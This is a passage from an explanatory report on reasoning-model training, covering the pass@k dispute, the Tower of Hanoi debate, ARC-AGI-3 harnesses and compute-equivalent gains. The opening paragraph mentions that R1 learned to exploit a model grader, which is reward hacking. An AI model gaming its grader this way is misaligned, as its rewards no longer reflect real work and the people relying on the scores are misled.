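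Developers also extended rewards to work that is hard to check, such as writing. One method is to have another model grade the work against a list of criteria. Clear criteria make the grading more consistent, but this method relies on the same kind of grader that R1 had learned to exploit.

Another change was to train models to avoid overlong chains of thought. R1 already used more tokens on harder problems. On mathematics contests from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simpler problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest, but its reasoning was still sometimes longer than easy questions required. A simple remedy is to slightly reduce the reward for long answers.

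With GRPO, a tiny length penalty can have a large effect on easy questions. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, but four are long and lose 0.01 points each. The mean reward is then 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. These are the same advantages they would get if the long attempts had been wrong. If only two of the eight attempts are correct and one of those is long, the penalty has little effect, since the short one gets +1.74 and the long one +1.72. The penalty therefore shortens reasoning mainly where the model already succeeds, although it could teach the model to skip checks it occasionally needs.

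## Whether training adds ability or brings it out

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far better at AIME problems than its base model. Such training may add ability, so that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or it may only elicit ability the base model already had, by making correct solutions common where they used to be rare. A test with one attempt per problem can't distinguish between the two, because the score rises either way.

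In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Their results started a dispute that is still open. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The measure they used, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, then

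pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 54 |
| 10 | 18 | 60 |
| 46 | 61 | 60 |
| 100 | 87 | 60 |
| 256 | 99 | 60 |

With one attempt, the trained model is 27 times as successful as the base model. Their curves cross at 46 attempts, and with 256 the trained model solves about 40 fewer problems than the base model.

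In a real test nobody knows p. Researchers draw n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over all problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the share of possible selections that contain no correct attempt. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50 per cent. Putting the observed success rate of 25 per cent into the first formula would give 43.75 per cent, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimate based on selections is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

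Whether a problem is "out of reach" also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve everything. Yue and colleagues reply on the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the size of the probability is what matters. Typing random tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce a particular 200-token solution about once in 10⁸⁹⁵ tries, whereas their base models needed a few hundred or a thousand.

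### The crossing in real models

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with Llama 3.1 8B. Other teams had trained the reasoning versions, mostly with GRPO. Each base model got the same prompt as its trained version, without worked examples.

On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Base models also overtook trained models with more attempts in programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

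Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
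| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained 3.2 points on new problems with one attempt and lost 4.4 points with 256 attempts. The early losses are tiny and depend on the algorithm. With Reinforce++, an alternative to GRPO, the model ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets in the experiment. The data are therefore stronger evidence that training failed to expand the range of problems the model could solve than that it always narrows that range.

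The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model alone solved four and the trained model alone solved one. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to solutions its trained version had written, although they checked this on only two AIME problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning concentrates a model on answers it could already reach.

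Distillation had a different effect. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 beat its base model no matter how many attempts the two were given. Distillation trains a model on text it would not have written itself, while reinforcement learning trains it only on its own attempts.

### Why training can narrow a model

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) attributes the narrowing to interference between problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that makes one solution more likely can make solutions to other problems less likely. Problems that the base model already solves often produce most of the rewards, and therefore most of the updates. Correct answers to problems it seldom solves then become even rarer, and once they stop appearing, training has no correct attempts at those problems to reward.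 In the experiments, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

In the example with 100 problems, this is how the trained model could stop solving 40 of them. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that performance over many attempts improved when they trained only on problems the model rarely solved and added a term that preserved its earlier solutions. At least part of the narrowing therefore comes from the usual training method and isn't inherent to reinforcement learning.

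### Lucky guesses

An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one 23 per cent of the time with 256 guesses and 64 per cent of the time with 1,024. A base model's high score over many attempts may therefore include correct answers that its reasoning doesn't support.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version of it and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge every chain several times. The base model still caught up when only answers counted, but under the stricter count the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing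 because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The evidence also comes from one pair of models and depends on a small judge model that Wen and colleagues acknowledge makes mistakes.

To check whether the models had reached correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning chains for the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. They found at least one correct chain for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On hard AIME problems, they found one for five of the base model's six and four of the trained model's six. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

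Such judgements are difficult, as shown by one of the base model's solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct. In the problem, 900 residents own 195 diamond rings, 367 sets of golf clubs, 562 garden spades and 900 bags of candy hearts. Exactly two of the four things are owned by 437 residents and exactly three by 234, and the question is how many residents own all four. After several failed approaches, the model added up the possessions to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculated 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled out, so the model reached the right answer, 73. Its method was sound, but a strict judge would reject the chain because of the arithmetic errors.

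Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning if correct chains lead to the right answer more often than flawed ones do. Suppose a fifth of all chains are correct, and that correct chains lead to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed ones 10 per cent. The average reward is then 0.26, and GRPO gives correct chains an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. This does not settle the dispute, because correct chains must already appear before training can favour them.

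Training also does not remove all flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, their model soon got most of the easier questions right almost every time, but a substantial share of its chains still contained errors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests how much a model's answer changes when researchers cut its chain short, and whether a second model can work out the answer from the chain. It concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure that the chain affects the answer or that the chain supports it.

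### Training for longer

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects for models to discover anything new. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes their alternative, ProRL. They trained DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for about 16,000 chip-hours on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They periodically replaced the reference copy, as DeepSeek had done. The model's score with one attempt per problem rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

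Wu and colleagues, who include four of the ProRL researchers, then compared the model with the one it was trained from, using far more attempts, up to 16,384 per problem on some puzzles. The results below are for the second version of the ProRL model.

| Which model solved the problem at least once | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
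| Neither | 793 |

Longer training did help the model solve some problems it had not solved before, 39 of them outside mathematics, but the model also stopped solving more than three times as many. Some of these changes are due to chance. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average will be solved in only about 63 per cent of tests with 1,000 attempts, so two tests of the same model would give different lists of solved problems. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

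Results on individual puzzles show that training can bring out ability the starting model already has, but can also narrow the range of problems it can solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model solved 96 per cent of problems with one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model. Both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, training raised the score with one attempt from 4 to 28 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40 per cent and the trained model 30 per cent.

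Wu and colleagues found net losses in all eight trained models they tested, though the losses were very small for the two with 14 billion parameters. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways. Imitating worked solutions preserved or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

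### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that reinforcement learning improved some Qwen models even when the rewards were random or wrong. A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so the models cannot have learned any mathematics from it. Training probably strengthened behaviors they already had.

If a Qwen model improves without useful feedback, a researcher who sees a higher score with a new reward can't credit that reward until they have checked that a random one doesn't produce the same gain. What the model saw in pretraining also matters. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether Qwen2.5-32B solved the easier problems by reasoning or by remembering them, because they did not know its training data.

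Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from the Qwen family of models. Yue and colleagues used mostly Qwen models, Wen and colleagues used only one Qwen base model and its trained version, and ProRL also began with a Qwen model. But Yue and colleagues also saw the narrowing in Llama 3.1 8B, and Wu and colleagues saw it in OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. After training, that model could solve 83 mathematics problems it couldn't solve before, but it could no longer solve 104 others.

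### What the base model has to supply

If all of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts had gone to problems it solved once in 10,000 tries, about 530 would have earned a reward. At one success in 10 billion tries, almost certainly none would have. Pretraining therefore first has to make the model able to solve a problem often enough for some training attempts to succeed.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite controlled studies that likewise emphasise the edge of a model's competence, where problems are hard but still solvable. Their own method gives the model a little help just beyond that edge. They first have the model attempt each problem 256 times to find those it rarely or never solves. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 of these problems, the weaker model learns to imitate them, and ordinary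 reinforcement learning follows. They repeat the cycle three times.

Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So very few outside examples can considerably widen the range of problems a model can solve. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do this alone, because the new ideas may have come from the stronger model. Also, two of the three tests were AIME competitions, where guessing can raise the score somewhat when a model gets 256 attempts.

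On balance, the experiments suggest that standard reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability the model already has, though it does add some on particular tasks. None of these comparisons involved a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues say on their project page that larger models and more training data could change the outcome, and that they had begun to compare DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero.

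### Why the answer matters

If training mostly elicits ability, a released base model can do more than ordinary tests reveal, and anyone who downloads it can bring out that ability later. This can take much less compute than pretraining, as it did for R1-Zero. Developers who test a base model with one attempt per problem before release would then underestimate what others can make it do. Hundreds of attempts per problem, or a trial run of reinforcement learning, would give a better estimate. Rules based on training compute would also be less reliable, because a model could become more capable with little additional compute.

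In practice, bringing out an ability can matter as much as adding one. A correct solution among 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. Zhang and colleagues used rounds of checking and repair to produce a single final answer for each problem. That answer was right as often as the underlying model got at least one of 16 separate attempts right, but the process took millions of tokens per problem. Training that makes a rare success routine avoids most of this computation. Without such training, a user can still use the rare successes if they have a reliable automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

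If reinforcement learning only brings out ability the base model already has, developers will eventually run out of rare successes to reinforce, and will then need a better base model or solutions from a stronger model. If longer and more varied training can keep adding ability, the same base model could keep improving for as long as developers can find problems whose answers a program can check.

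## The Tower of Hanoi dispute and the limits of longer reasoning

A longer chain of thought gives a model more room to find a solution. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that the extra reasoning stops helping once a problem takes enough steps. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. They distrusted mathematics competitions as tests, partly because the AIME 2024 problems may have leaked into the training data. Models did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while people did better.

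- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n discs has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, with no disc ever on top of a smaller one. There are three pegs, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
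- In Blocks World, stacks of blocks have to end up in a given order, and only the top block of a stack can move.

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the moves and counted an attempt as a failure if it contained an illegal move.

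On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Chains of thought grew with the puzzle at first but became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly well below their token limit. The shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues saw it as a sign of a fundamental limit on what thinking can achieve.

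The researchers also put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This may have been because the models already knew this famous algorithm, so the researchers repeated the test with the less familiar Checker Jumping and got the same result. But the pseudocode for that puzzle describes a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. The Tower of Hanoi result is therefore stronger evidence that the models failed at carrying out a method rather than at finding one.

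### The replies

The most prominent reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 discs but not the 8,191 needed for 13. Apple later dropped all puzzles with more than 12 discs. But a solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that models chose to stop early, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

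The limit on output length could explain short answers, but not illegal moves. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves needed. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that a limit of 30,000 tokens never cut an answer short in its Tower of Hanoi tests. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. The output limit matters for the largest puzzles, but it does not explain the collapse.

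Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, and that Apple had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles in a revised version, but pointed out that the models they had tested already collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they had not tested, had little trouble at that size. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The early collapse was therefore a weakness of particular models, and the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

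Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. A correct program does show that a model has access to the method, which is enough for a user who can run the program, but it doesn't show that the model can carry out all 32,767 moves itself.

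The last objection is that if one wrong move in a complete list counts as total failure, even a low error rate will produce a collapse at some puzzle size. This doesn't make the scoring wrong, since some real procedures also fail after one mistake. Apple's experiments show that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even one they knew, but they don't show that reasoning itself breaks down at a certain size.

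### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent and permanent, it gets all n moves right with probability pⁿ. Each extra disc roughly doubles n.

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

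In the 99 per cent column, the model is equally reliable on every move, but its score falls from 73 per cent to almost nothing as five discs are added, because the solution takes more moves.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy the number rises to about 693, and at 99.99 per cent to about 6,931. The improvement from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would hardly show on an ordinary test, but it lets the model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

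To measure this without any planning, they gave models a list of words with a number for each, then a sequence of words whose numbers the models had to add. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six when answering directly, while R1 could add over 100. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step. Adding numbers is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, since a model can in theory add them in parallel.

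But real errors are not independent. When Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into a conversation's history, models that answered directly made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected. Accuracy per move also seems to depend on puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles.

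Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different curve. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text until they cross a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. In the simplest version of their formula, with two directions in which errors can go, accuracy on a task of length c is

a = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where r is a noise rate. If a model succeeds half the time at length 100, this curve predicts 94 per cent at length 50 and 16 per cent at length 200. A constant error rate would give 71 and 25 per cent. Accuracy thus stays high for longer and then falls faster, which looks even more like a collapse. The general formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, including the Tower of Hanoi, though it failed completely on one task. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, so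 these results, like the reruns of Apple's puzzles, are poor evidence about models from late 2026.

### Why checking changes the calculation

The formula pⁿ assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Suppose a model makes a mistake on one move in 1,000 but notices and fixes 90 per cent of its mistakes before going on. Then only one move in 10,000 stays wrong, and the model's chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle rises from 36 to 90 per cent.

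In the Tower of Hanoi, a legal move in the wrong direction only makes the solution longer, because every arrangement can still lead to the goal and Apple did not require the shortest solution. Only an illegal move in the final list invalidates the solution, and a model can catch one while drafting the list in its chain of thought. But the models Apple tested seldom recovered from mistakes on large puzzles. They often settled on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of their thinking on it. *LEAD* (2026) likewise traces failures on long tasks to mistakes that build up without recovery.

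Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built the correction into the software around the model. Their system, MAKER, solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without an error, using relatively small models without reasoning training. Each request covers one move and includes only the information needed for it. The software asks repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and discards badly formatted responses, which are more likely to be wrong. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

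1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The table applies this to a model that gets 99 per cent of moves right.

| Lead needed (k) | Wrong moves after voting | Success on 1,023 moves | Success on 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 0.003% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.999% | 99% |

The number of votes needed therefore grows slowly compared with the length of the task. As with self-consistency, voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. People also had to divide the task into steps beforehand. MAKER shows that unreliable steps need not limit the length of a task, but it doesn't show how a model would find the right steps in an unfamiliar problem.

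### When extra steps add little

Many questions don't require a long procedure. Sprague and colleagues' 2024 survey *To CoT or not to CoT?* found that written steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Later reasoning models often write more than a question needs. On Apple's easy puzzles, the models often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking.

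*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tests how much of the extra text is necessary by training models with a penalty for tokens written after the first correct answer. If a chain of 6,000 tokens first reaches the right answer at token 4,000, the penalty is one third. The penalty does not apply to tokens spent correcting an earlier wrong answer. Qwen3-8B's chains became 28 per cent shorter, and its average accuracy over seven tests fell from 69.9 to 68.7 per cent. Qwen3-32B's chains became 40 per cent shorter, and its accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen3-8B's chains shrank by up to 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

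Most of the removed text was therefore unnecessary, but it was not lowering accuracy, since accuracy fell slightly without it. Other studies report that longer chains can reduce accuracy. For example, reasoning can lead a model away from a correct answer, as it sometimes did with GPT-3 in 2022. The common finding that wrong answers have longer chains is weaker evidence that length reduces accuracy, as it was for o3, because hard problems can cause both long chains and wrong answers.

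Extra length can also help if it contains new attempts. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, found that chains grew longer but more repetitive under ordinary reinforcement learning. They changed the training to penalise short chains only when the answer was wrong, and to penalise repetition. This improved results by an average of 4.4 per cent on tasks like those used in training and 2.7 per cent on others.

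Longer reasoning can't solve a problem that has no solution. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) shows a model repeating itself on an impossible version of the Tower of Hanoi with 18 discs, in which the number of moves for each disc must follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). If the sequence starts with the smallest disc, that disc may move only once and then blocks the target peg. If it starts with the largest, the second-largest disc may also move only once but needs at least two moves. The useful response would have been to prove that the puzzle is impossible and stop.

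### ARC-AGI-3

The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 also require many dependent moves, but the player first has to discover the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* first reported a score of 0.37 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

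The scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the formula is

(human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where that player needed 10 scores only 1 per cent, so a very low score does not mean that a model solved almost nothing. Thinking doesn't count as an action, which rewards models that work things out before they move.

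By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI then reported 38.3 per cent with the memory settings described earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that companies could use general settings available to every customer if they reported the settings and the cost, but could not use software built for the test. In an earlier experiment with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

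In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness and notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The title goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also kept its reasoning when it scored 38.3 per cent, so much of the difference between that and 99.9 per cent probably comes from the newer model. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, while the higher score is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's memory settings could get. The news site EconoTimes still reported the same two scores on 28 October.

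With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. ARC Prize found that Astra kept compact notes on the state of a game, such as the current level, the position of a mechanism and the effect of each control. These notes serve the same purpose as the written rows in the cups puzzle. Long-time sceptic Gary Marcus called the result impressive, but he also wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is and that he expects many problems on open-ended real tasks.

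ARC-AGI-3 doesn't directly test the weakness Apple found. Its games show the result of every action, so a model can notice a mistake and change its plan. The models Apple tested had to write the whole list of moves before anything outside the model checked it.

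## How large the jump was and what it means for forecasts and rules

Test scores alone don't show how large a step reasoning models were. OpenAI's o1 gained 65 points over GPT-4o on AIME 2024 but only a few on some other tests, and points on different tests aren't comparable. The compute-equivalent gain puts these improvements on a common scale. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new method. A compute-equivalent gain of ten means that reasoning improved the score as much as training an ordinary model with ten times the compute would have.

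### From a score to training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated this gain for Epoch AI in 2025. They took a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its pretraining compute. On a simple curve of this kind, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · log₁₀ C

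P is the share of correct answers, C is pretraining compute, and a and b are constants. Ho and Berg then used the curve to find how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score. They divided that figure by the pretraining compute of the ordinary model used for comparison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds rise by 1.5 with each tenfold increase.

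| Pretraining compute (operations) | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | −3.0 | 5% |
| 10²⁴ | −1.5 | 18% |
| 10²⁵ | 0 | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.5 | 82% |
| 10²⁷ | 3.0 | 95% |

An ordinary model pretrained with 10²⁵ operations scores 50 per cent, and reasoning training raises its score to 82 per cent. Without reasoning training, a model would need 10²⁶ operations of pretraining to reach 82 per cent, so reasoning training raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

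The estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If the log-odds rose by 1.0 per tenfold increase, the same improvement would count as a 32-fold gain, and if they rose by 2.0, as a 5.6-fold gain. The estimate also depends on where the models are on the curve. With a slope of 1.5, going from 50 to 52 per cent is a 1.1-fold gain, while going from 95 to 97 per cent is a 2.3-fold gain. A few badly written questions can therefore change the estimate a great deal when scores are near the top of a test.

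### About tenfold, within wide limits

On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high reasoning effort had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Epoch AI also compared GPT-4o with other OpenAI reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Yet the reasoning models most likely needed less than 20 per cent more training compute than the ordinary ones. R1 may have needed even less extra compute. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, which is about 5 per cent of the roughly $6 million that Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates for pretraining its base model.

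Ho and Berg separated the effect of training from that of longer thinking by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with extended thinking on or off. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were tenfold, for example, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2, because 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training also came from longer output. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

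Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. Few models have both published scores and known training compute, and some test questions may have leaked into training data. The estimates also assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which is a guess, and that o3 came from GPT-4o, when it may have come from GPT-4.1. The gain also grows with the token budget, so no single figure describes a model's gain.

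Another problem probably makes the estimates too low. Newer GPT models improved partly because of better pretraining methods, but the curve is drawn as if all the improvement came from compute. That makes it too steep, so it understates how much extra compute the ordinary model would need to catch up. For very large gains, the comparison is also hypothetical, because there isn't enough text in the world for a pretraining run that large.

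The gain varied widely between tasks. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, including GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. On most of the others it added more than five points. Ease of checking explains the difference only roughly, since reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. Because benchmarks favour checkable tasks, an improvement on 90 per cent of them does not imply an improvement in 90 per cent of jobs.

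### Two measures of the pace

A tenfold gain could be a single event or the start of faster progress. Two long-running measures help to tell these apart.

The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A composite is useful because no single test suits both the models of 2023 and those of 2026. For a mathematics index on a similar scale, Epoch AI gives the statistical model behind it. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

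1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all of these together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the best models from December 2021 to December 2025. Their scores on Epoch's capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 1.9 times as fast, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

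METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the second measure. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has a model try each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to predict how the model's chance of success changes with the time a task takes people. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

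In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated how long the horizon takes to double. The last column converts this into yearly growth.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

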